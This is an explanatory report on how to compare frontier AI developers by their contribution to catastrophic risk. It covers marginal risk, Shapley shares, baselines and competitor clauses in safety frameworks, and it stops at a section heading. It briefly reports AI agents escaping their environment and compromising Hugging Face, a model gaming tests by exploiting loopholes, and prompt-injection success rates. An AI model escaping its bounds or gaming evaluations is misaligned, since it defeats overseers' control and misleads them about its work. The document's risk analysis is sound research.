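# Comparing AI developers by their contribution to catastrophic risk

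## What does it mean to compare developers by catastrophic risk?

Comparing AI developers by catastrophic risk means trying to estimate how much each company adds to the chance of a disaster. The companies compared are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Several organisations already rank them by how safely they behave. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). These rankings do not show how much risk each company adds, and the field has no accepted measure of that. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes the unsolved question of how to conceive of risk in a way that allows comparison and also captures how risk builds up across the whole industry.

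### Catastrophic risk and its routes

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or worse. California's Senate Bill 53, a September 2025 law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a much lower threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident to which a frontier model materially contributes. Meta's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets no number but requires effects that are large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible. A company could rank high under the Californian definition, because its models might help with a costly cyberattack, and low under a definition that counts only threats to humanity's future.

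The harm can happen in three main ways. Misuse occurs when people deliberately use a model to cause harm, for instance to build a biological weapon. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its developer's intentions in ways people cannot stop. Structural harm arises from conditions that many actors create together, such as competition that pushes companies to skip precautions, or control over powerful AI concentrated among so few people or organizations that nobody can hold them in check.

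*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the capabilities for a scenario in which humans lose control with no clear path to regaining it, though the systems were improving in relevant areas. That summer, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The incident fell far short of that scenario, but the systems did act outside the bounds their developer had set.

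The structural route is the easiest to leave out. The 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) placed power centralization and competitive dynamics among the most severe risks, alongside dangerous capabilities and weapons. Yet *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, covers twelve company safety policies, and none of them lists either structural risk among the threats it covers. The Californian definition also misses most structural harm because it requires a single incident. A comparison that relies on company policies and legal filings will therefore cover weapons and cyberattacks at length but include very little about races between developers.

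### The companies usually compared

The Future of Life Institute's list has nine companies, and most comparisons cover a subset of them. The companies differ in how they release their models. A closed model stays on the company's servers, and customers use it through an app or an API, which lets their own software send it requests. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify.

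| Company | Main models | Usual form of release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude | Closed; apps and API, with restricted access for some models |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT | Mostly closed; ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and an API, plus a few open-weight models |
| Google DeepMind (UK/US) | Gemini | Closed; Google's products and an API, with open weights for the smaller Gemma models |
| Meta (US) | Llama, Muse | Open weights for Llama; a mix of open and closed since |
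| xAI (US) | Grok | Closed at first release; app, social network X and API, with open weights for some older versions |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral | A mix of open-weight and API-only models |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek | Open weights, plus an app and API |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | Qwen | Open weights for many models; API only for some of the largest |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM | Open weights for its main models, plus an API |

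The Future of Life Institute chose the nine companies by the capability of their models and their continued investment, rather than by how much risk they pose. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had no model among the ten most capable at the time of selection. The list omits Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which have all published their own safety policies.

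### Care, model danger and contribution

People who ask which company is most dangerous may want to know how careful each company is, how dangerous its current models are, or how much it adds to the total risk.

Care describes a company's conduct. It includes testing, internal governance, openness about incidents, and safeguards, which are any measures that lower the chance of harm from a model, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and security. It also includes the company's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Evidence of care can go out of date quickly. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute wrote that Z.ai had no published framework. By November, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) had set out a framework for open-weight models, with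 Z.ai staff among the contributors.

Model danger depends on what a model can do and on how well its safeguards hold, and one company's models can differ widely. In tests by the startup Gray Swan, which iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest model to hijack with hidden instructions, which succeeded in 2.3% of cases within 15 attacks. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, exploited loopholes to score well without doing the task in 62.8% of cases. A model can also behave well on one test and still have the capabilities that worry its developer most. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of such cheating, 0.8%, but OpenAI rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity risk and "High" for biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

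A developer's contribution is the part of total catastrophic risk that one assigns to it under a stated rule. Measuring it always requires a comparison with some other state of the world. The nearest standard term is marginal risk, the risk a model or company adds relative to a stated baseline. Bengio and colleagues measure a release against the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. One of OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, as METR quotes it, compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. A mediocre chatbot released today could therefore add almost nothing relative to existing technology but a substantial amount relative to the 2021 tools.

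A company that takes more care than another can still contribute more to catastrophic risk if its models would be more dangerous without safeguards. Let H be the yearly chance that a company's models would lead to a catastrophe without safeguards, and let s be the share of that chance its safeguards remove. The remaining risk is H × (1 − s).

- A careful company at the frontier has H = 1% and s = 80%, which leaves 0.2% a year.
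- A careless company far behind has H = 0.1% and s = 10%, which leaves 0.09% a year.

The careful company's models carry more than twice the risk of the careless company's. Even with no safeguards, the careless company's risk would reach only 0.1%. However, this order depends on the size of the gap between the two companies. With these safeguards, the careless company's risk exceeds the careful company's once its H passes about 0.22%, a little over a fifth of the careful company's H.

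Carelessness does not by itself hold a company back. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a web supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, cites Volkswagen's emissions cheating and Boeing's 737 MAX as evidence that companies that cut corners often stay competitive, because they save time and money. At present, though, the companies rated most careful are largely the ones with the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the Future of Life Institute's three highest grades in July. In November, they also had the three top-scoring models among those that Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) compared on a general capability index: Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. General capability is only a rough stand-in for H, but anyone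 who assumes that the company ranked lowest on safety contributes the most risk may well pick the wrong company.

### Direct and indirect parts

The calculation above counts only harm from a company's own models. A fuller account splits contribution into direct and indirect parts.

The direct parts are misuse of the company's models and loss of control of its systems. Both can arise before public release. Internal deployment, a company's use of its own models before or without release, can lead to loss of control, and the Californian law requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of this risk. Misuse can also come from inside, if a company's leaders or a government client use its models to seize power.

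A developer also contributes to risk indirectly, through its effects on other companies. It can speed up its rivals by publishing methods, by proving that an approach works, or by drawing money and talent into the field. It can also lead them to act more or less safely. Competition may set off what Bengio and colleagues call a race to the bottom, in which each actor drops precautions to gain an advantage. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach dangerous limits, and some of them made their pledges conditional on what competitors do. Those conditions are fairly direct evidence that one company's precautions depend on another's conduct. A company can also raise the general standard by showing that a safeguard is affordable or by supporting a law that binds everyone,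 in which case this part of its contribution to risk is negative.

Direct and indirect contributions overlap when they are added up across the whole industry. Suppose one company's research lets a rival build a dangerous model two years early, and a terrorist then uses that model. The harm belongs to both the rival's direct contribution and the first company's indirect contribution, so a sum over all companies counts it twice unless some rule divides it between them.

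People have proposed four criteria for judging a developer's contribution, and each covers different parts of it. Research output affects risk mainly indirectly, because rivals can use what a company publishes. Safety research can lower the risk from everyone's systems. Capability research also has a direct effect, because it makes the company's own models more powerful. Much of the direct risk depends on how a company releases and uses its models, which determines who can misuse them and how much freedom they have inside the company. Open weights also have an indirect effect, since other developers can build on them. Safety practice determines s in the calculation above, and competitors may also adopt it. Commercial pressure causes harm only by changing the other three, for example by hastening a release or shortening a test, and a company under pressure passes some of it on to its rivals.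 Adding up scores on the four criteria would therefore count some effects twice.

### Who wants the comparison

Regulators have to decide which companies to regulate and what duties to impose. For that they need the absolute level of risk, an estimate of how far a rule would lower it, and a test that companies can apply in advance. California's law, according to the text in AGORA, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. Both thresholds are proxies for risk that are comparatively easy to check. The legislature wrote that it wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but conceded that they might pose significant catastrophic risk later.

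A job seeker's decision depends on a much smaller quantity, the difference that one more employee makes. An engineer who speeds up training and a specialist who secures model weights could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same company. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, publicly compared it with OpenAI in a post that TheWrap quotes. He wrote that many at OpenAI had not deeply internalised the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but were locked in a race. His comparison covers attitudes and incentives, but not which company adds more risk or what a particular person could change by joining either.

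Investors may care about their own losses or about the effects of their money, and they need different figures to assess each. The Future of Life Institute notes that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended within days of its public release in June 2026. Such an order can cost shareholders money even if the model would never have hurt anyone. An investor who wants to avoid adding to catastrophic risk has to ask what extra capital would let the company do.

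Customers mostly need to know how a model will behave in their own product. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index for this purpose that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A hospital can use such a score to choose a model without judging which developers are speeding up the AI race.

Campaigners need to know how much total risk would fall if a company met their demands, weighted by the chance that it will. The best target may therefore be a mid-ranked company that cares about its reputation. Some campaigners have little use for a ranking. *If Anyone Builds It* holds that no team using anything like current methods could build superintelligence without catastrophe, and that Anthropic looks good only because observers grade "on a curve". On that view, total risk is what matters, and even the best-behaved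 company is far from safe.

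## How much of the risk belongs to one developer when rivals would act anyway?

A developer can argue that it is responsible for little of the total risk because rivals would build similar models anyway. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes a version of this argument from Anthropic's May 2025 safety policy. The policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that in that case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Whether that is true depends on how the companies' risks combine and on the rule for dividing a risk that several companies create together.

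### Three rules for dividing shared risk

A developer's but-for contribution is the total risk with the developer minus the total risk without it. The simplest calculation assumes that rivals behave the same either way. A fuller one allows that they might move faster or slower, or take more or less care, if the developer did not exist.

A company's marginal risk depends on the baseline. If the baseline is today's world without that company, its marginal risk equals its but-for contribution. If the baseline is a world with no modern AI, its marginal risk includes all the harm its models could cause on their own, even if a rival's models could cause the same harm.

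A Shapley share is a developer's added risk, averaged over every order in which the developers could have entered. The idea comes from game theory, where Shapley (1953), in *A Value for n-Person Games*, introduced it as a way to value a player's position in a game with many players. In words, as Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, put it, the value is what a player can be expected to add to a randomly formed coalition. For n developers, the share of developer i is:

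φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out developer i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of developers in S, and v(S) is the total risk if they were the only developers. The bracket on the right is the risk that developer i adds by joining S. The bracket on the left is the fraction of all orders of entry in which exactly the developers in S enter before developer i.

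Shapley derived this rule from four axioms, and no other rule satisfies them all. The shares add up to the total. Two developers that add the same risk to every group get equal shares, and a developer that adds nothing to any group gets zero. If the total is the sum of two separate risks, a developer's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two.

Applying the rule takes a lot of information. The Future of Life Institute's nine companies form 512 possible groups, counting the empty one, and the formula requires a total risk for each. These include cases nobody has observed, such as a world in which only Mistral and xAI build frontier models.

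### Three two-company cases

With two companies, the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. The table compares three ways in which their risks could combine.

| How the risks combine | Total risk | But-for contribution, each | Marginal risk against a world with neither company, each | Shapley share, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate: either model alone creates a 10% risk, and a second adds nothing | 10% | 0 points | 10 points | 5 points |
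| Independent: each model creates its own 1% risk | 1.99% | 0.99 points | 1 point | 0.995 points |
| Complementary: a 10% risk arises only if both models exist | 10% | 10 points | 0 points | 5 points |

The duplicate case could describe a terrorist who needs one capable model and does not care whose it is. If only one company leaves, the risk stays at 10%, so each company's but-for contribution is zero, even though the risk would vanish if both left. The Shapley share averages what a company adds over the two possible orders of entry. A company adds 10 percentage points if it enters first and nothing if it enters second, so its share is 5 points.

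Unrelated accidents fit the independent case. The chance that neither company causes a catastrophe is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, so the total risk is 1.99%. Removing one company lowers it to 1%, a difference of 0.99 percentage points. All the rules give nearly the same answer here because the risks barely overlap.

In the complementary case, an attack might need one model to design a weapon and another to plan its delivery. Either company could end the whole 10% risk by leaving, so each has a but-for contribution of 10 percentage points. These contributions add up to 20 points, twice the actual risk. The Shapley share again averages what a company adds when it comes first, which is zero, and when it comes second, which is 10 points, so each company's share is 5 points.

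People who argue about whether rivals excuse a developer often have different cases in mind. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* compares AI developers to laboratories that make pathogens more dangerous, and imagines a laboratory whose poor security carries a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The existence of other careless laboratories would hardly excuse it. A marginal calculation would not excuse it either, because leaks from separate laboratories are close to independent. With ten such laboratories, each would still add about 0.91 percentage points to the monthly risk. The analogy is therefore an objection to assuming that one developer's risk duplicates its rivals', and a much weaker objection to using marginal risk as a measure.

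*Marginal risk is BS* also argues that, with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reply to the post disputes this with an example in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance. If those are chances of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96%. Each developer's marginal risk is then 3.2 percentage points, about a thirty-first of the total. Independent risks overlap more as they grow, so on very pessimistic assumptions one company's departure reduces the total risk only slightly, even without any duplication.

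### Which rule fits which decision

But-for contribution suits decisions that one party makes alone while others carry on. A company considering whether to stop needs to know how much total risk would fall if it did. An engineer considering a job there needs to make the same calculation on a smaller scale, accounting for who would otherwise take the job.

A government that can bind every company should compare total risk with and without a proposed rule. If it instead considered how much restricting each duplicate company alone would reduce the risk, it would find no benefit in restricting either and would leave the 10% risk in place.

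Marginal risk suits decisions about a single release because it estimates how much the release would change the risk, given the models already available. But the company needs an older baseline or an estimate of the total to judge whether the resulting level of risk is acceptable.

The Shapley share works well for dividing a bill, such as a levy, an insurance pool or damages, because the shares add up to the whole. But it poorly predicts what happens if a company leaves. If two duplicate companies each have a 5-point share of a 10% risk and one leaves, the total stays at 10% and the other's share rises to 10 points. Shares also shrink as companies join, so a developer could appear to improve only because it has more rivals. With ten duplicate companies, each has a 1-point share, though the total is still 10%.

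Courts face this problem when several companies expose the same person to the same danger. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company could argue that the other mines would have made the worker ill anyway, so a but-for test would clear all five. Williams and colleagues write that courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each company liable, because their doctrines drop the test when several parties contribute to a harm. Without such a doctrine, a negligent employer could escape liability if enough others were also negligent.

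Their policy brief cites no judgment or statute for the example and does not attempt a full legal analysis, so it is better evidence of the reasoning than of how a court would treat an AI developer. They expect the case for liability to be particularly strong against a company that recognises a risk, adds safeguards and later weakens them because a rival did. Such a company could hardly call the harm unforeseeable. A court would still have to divide the damages. In the mine example, the Shapley rule would assign each mine a fifth of the damages, because each completes the dangerous dose in a fifth of all possible orderings of the mines.

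### Choosing a baseline

Williams and colleagues, who work at or with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, consider marginal risk a generally sensible measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so the absolute risk from a model is hard to estimate, but comparing it with a baseline can still be informative. They list four possible baselines: human performance on a task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model, and a competitor's model.

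Alaga and Chen make a simpler distinction in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the companies did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

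The choice of baseline can reverse a judgement about whether a release is acceptable. Suppose that five companies release models in turn, and each release raises the yearly risk of catastrophe by 0.3 points. Each company might accept that increase if it compares its model with those already available. Compared with the technology of 2023, however, the fifth release brings the added risk to 1.5 points. Alaga and Chen warn that individual models may appear safe in this way while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers name their baseline, disclose more about risk factors and be ready to reduce the cumulative risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

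*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a model with other language models can be useful for judging a particular release. But it warns that, with more models appearing every year, such a baseline could let overall risk grow exponentially. The danger is greatest if a company compares each open-weight release with its own previous one.

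*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if a company takes into account the systems it expects competitors to build when it estimates its marginal risk, it may behave recklessly partly because it expects them to be reckless, and they may reason the same way. The paper also recommends expressing marginal risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage increase means many more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks.

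For open-weight models, a baseline comparison at release can also miss later harm. Tse and colleagues argue that a model adds little risk if it only replicates capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. However, people can fine-tune downloaded weights and weaken their safety protections, so the model that causes harm may differ from the one the company compared. Tse and colleagues add that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

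Other industries use relative standards too, but usually to keep safety from falling. Under GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. An AI developer that compares itself with a less careful rival can use the comparison to justify letting its own safety standards fall. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

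### How safety frameworks refer to competitors

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | Reference to other developers' models, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world |
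| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if a rival developed or released a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | It might adjust security levels if its model had no meaningfully different capabilities from public models with weaker security |
| Meta | A model reached the "critical" threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
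| Microsoft | It considered the capability a model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Its thresholds covered help beyond publicly available research or existing tools, which might include other models |

The six clauses differ a good deal in strength. Anthropic and OpenAI described when they might weaken safeguards they had already promised. Microsoft and Amazon used outside tools to judge whether a model was dangerous, and Amazon did not mention rival models by name.

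Meta's definition is a but-for test, so once two companies have released equally dangerous models, neither model is essential to the threat and neither would meet the threshold. The first release might meet it, but a second developer could avoid the threshold by releasing later. Williams and colleagues note that Meta doesn't make clear how it applies the definition in practice.

Anthropic broadened its clause between 2023 and 2024. The 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and required Anthropic to consult government authorities. The October 2024 version dropped the emergency condition and covered any developer that passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. It required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

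### What a company would have to show

A company that wanted to lower its safeguards on these grounds would have to establish that a rival's model has passed a capability threshold. Companies find this difficult even with their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter ASL-3 protections without determining whether the model definitely required them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on press releases and benchmark results, which can be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated. If it overestimates the rival's model, it may relax its safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist. Joint testing could help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models.

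The company also has to establish that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards. This is hard because some safeguards are confidential, others leave no clear trace in a model's behaviour, and two developers may use different techniques that work equally well. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies could judge a rival's safeguards reliably, because companies appear to lack rigorous ways to evaluate even their own. Competitive pressure could also bias a company towards overrating its own precautions and underrating a rival's.

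Finally, the company must show that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. None of the frameworks explains how to carry out these assessments, and OpenAI sets no numerical limit for a "meaningful" increase, nor does Anthropic for a "small" one. The answer also depends on the type of harm.

For misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that would have to hold even if the two models were equally capable:

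- Awareness: people who want to cause harm know about the rival's less protected model. Williams and colleagues call this questionable, because information about its dangerous capabilities may not be public.
- Low switching costs: they can move to that model with little difficulty. This is probably true in most cases, but moving from a closed model to an open one can take computing resources and technical skill.
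- No complementarity: using both models gives them no additional help. Williams and colleagues think this unlikely, because models with different strengths may enable more harm together than either could alone.

Suppose ten groups want to carry out an attack. Six know of a rival's unprotected model, and the other four try only the famous chatbot they already use. If the chatbot's owner removes its safeguards because the capability is "already available", the number of groups with effective help rises from six to ten. Removing the safeguards adds risk even though the two models have the same capabilities, because four of the groups would not have used the rival's model.

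The harm from accidents generally grows with the number of people exposed. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice or worsens a user's mental illness, a second chatbot with the same fault harms additional users. Few such cases would count as catastrophic, but the same is true of larger harms that depend on how widely people deploy a system.

The case for relaxing safeguards because rivals would act anyway is weakest for loss of control, since a rival's poorly controlled model does not make a developer's own model safer. Williams and colleagues observe that if one risky model has a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, two could double that chance, as in the independent case above. The total could rise further if escaped systems exchanged code or strategies.

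### How relative standards can erode

Even perfect assessments could lead to falling standards. The first path Williams and colleagues describe is a race to the bottom. If companies measure themselves against competitors, the least responsible developer can set the standard for everyone. If one company lowers its safeguards, several others could quickly do the same to avoid falling behind commercially.

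Standards may also fall so gradually that nobody reacts. Each company accepts a small increase in risk that seems reasonable on its own, the others include it in their next baseline, and the total rises. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of the same problem under the name "risk creep". Nobody has shown that either process caused a particular change in safeguards, and the brief presents both as plausible scenarios.

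OpenAI tried to prevent a race to the bottom by attaching conditions to the clause that lets it adjust its safeguards in response to a rival. It said in April 2025 that it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and establish that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

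The last condition still leaves considerable room to weaken safeguards. Suppose two companies have models that would each carry a 1% yearly risk without safeguards. The careful company's safeguards remove 90% of that risk, leaving 0.1%, and the other company's remove 50%, leaving 0.5%. The careful company could weaken its safeguards until they removed only 51% and still be the more protective of the two, though its own risk would rise almost fivefold, to 0.49%. If the risks are independent, the total would rise from about 0.60% to 0.99%, and the condition on overall risk ought to forbid the change. If both models serve the same attackers, who always choose the easier one, the total would stay at 0.5% and OpenAI could permit the change. The protection therefore depends on how the company that wants to relax its safeguards judges that the risks combine.

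### The companies' case for the clauses

The strongest argument for the clauses is that some safeguards do little good unless everyone adopts them. If attackers can easily obtain an equally capable unprotected model, a company may spend large amounts on filters and security without protecting anyone. The same money and staff might reduce more risk elsewhere. Google DeepMind wrote in its September 2025 framework that certain safeguards lose much of their social value unless the industry applies them broadly.

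Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses to improve safety while others continue without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest safeguards remain at the frontier and set the pace. The developer that paused also loses some of its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this collective action problem had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

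This defence is reasonable for duplicate risks. A developer that promised to maintain every safeguard, whatever others do, could take on a heavy burden for almost no benefit. But the argument supports common rules at least as strongly as individual exceptions, because only joint action lowers duplicate risks. Anthropic accepts much of this. In its policy, it separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it calls for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers.

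The defence is less convincing for loss of control, where one developer's precautions can reduce risk even if its rivals take none. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when many actors can build powerful AI, how each builds it matters enormously, and that keeping control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains and inspects it. On that view, having careless rivals is a poor reason for a developer to train its own systems less carefully.

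### Which clauses remain in current frameworks

Companies often rewrite these documents, so the October 2025 wording of the Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon clauses may no longer be current. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It dropped that line in the September version but kept the comparison on security. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* still found several companies measuring risk relative to competitors.

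OpenAI's clause dates from the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called that framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the document by August. The April 2025 conditions therefore show what OpenAI once promised, but they are a weak basis for predicting what it would do if a rival released a dangerous model now.

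Anthropic has replaced its clause. Version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 2026, no longer contains the sentence about lowering required safeguards. Anthropic can still use competitors' risks to help justify continued development or deployment, but it must then disclose more. If it judges the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high and relies partly on marginal risk, it must publish:

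- how its models' capabilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- any benefits of maintaining its models or advancing the frontier; and
- what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it themselves. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers. This makes the slow accumulation of risk harder to overlook, although Anthropic still decides whether the conditions apply.

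The policy also raises Anthropic's standards in some cases, based on where its competitors stand. These commitments mainly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable one, Anthropic must delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can. If a competitor has a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

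Anthropic now uses both of the baselines that Alaga and Chen distinguish. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons compares a team using the model with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. Its marginal risk analysis accounts for the risks from other developers' current systems. A model could therefore cross the weapons threshold while Anthropic argues that it adds little to the risk from rivals' models.

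## Does a developer's research raise or lower the risk?

Rivals might build similar models anyway, but how soon depends partly on what they learn from the developer that built one first. Large developers do both capability research, which can bring dangerous systems sooner, and safety research, which can make everyone's systems safer. Sometimes a single project includes both.

### How methods spread

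When a dangerous AI capability arrives earlier, the risk is higher because people have less time to prepare. If a model that can help someone build a biological weapon appears in 2027 rather than 2028, governments have one less year to improve disease surveillance, and safety researchers have one less year to test safeguards. How much risk this adds depends on how well they would have used the time.

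Methods spread most visibly through published papers. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT series. Staff also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, recounts how Geoffrey Irving built up OpenAI's work on training language models with human feedback and later left for DeepMind. A commenter on the essay pointed out that Anthropic had also set up this kind of training early on, but thought this was weak evidence of what outsiders would have done, since many of the same people were involved.

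A rival can also imitate a product without reading a paper or hiring anyone. Every competitor learned from ChatGPT's success in early 2023 that a chatbot could reach a mass audience, which was useful to know even without the technical details.

Anthropic now withholds some findings partly to slow this spread. METR reviewed the company's internal data between August and October 2026 to measure how fast its models were improving. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful before the report was published. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also called the material commercially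 sensitive, so the redactions are only partial evidence that the methods would help rivals. The redactions make METR's conclusions harder to check, as McCandlish accepts.

### Who moves the frontier

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, took the lead between then and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

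These figures allow a simple estimate of how much a leading developer speeds up the frontier. The top score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. At that rate, a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress (2 ÷ 14.5 × 52 ≈ 7.2). If the leader had never existed and everyone else had carried on as before, the frontier would have reached each level about seven weeks later.

The median stay at the top does not independently confirm this estimate. The lead changed 17 times in about 28 months, or once every seven weeks, and a frontier rising 14 to 15 points a year gains about two points in that time. Epoch also counts models rather than companies. GPT-5 lost the lead after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, which scored only half a point higher, and removing OpenAI would have removed both models.

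A better test takes one company's leading models and looks for the first rival model to reach the same score. Epoch's scores allow this for three OpenAI models that led the index:

| OpenAI model | Score and release date | First rival at about that level | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.72, 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (155.55), 5 February 2026 | 56 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.91, 5 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (158.27), 28 May 2026 | 84 days |
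| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.29, 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (161.00), 9 June 2026 | 47 days |

The delays run from about seven to twelve weeks, so the simple estimate is roughly right for OpenAI in this period, though at the low end. The last row counts Claude Fable 5 as matching GPT-5.5 Pro, although it scored 0.29 points less. Epoch treats any increase as a change of lead and sometimes revises old scores. ProPakistani reports another edition of the index in which Claude Fable 5 led by a point. Epoch's uncertainty range for each model spans more than ten points, so it is unclear which was ahead.

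Different companies lead on other measures. In March 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro led Epoch's index, Anthropic had the highest rating on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes for the better of two answers. Stanford HAI (2026) lists the Arena ratings as 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI.

### What happens without the leader

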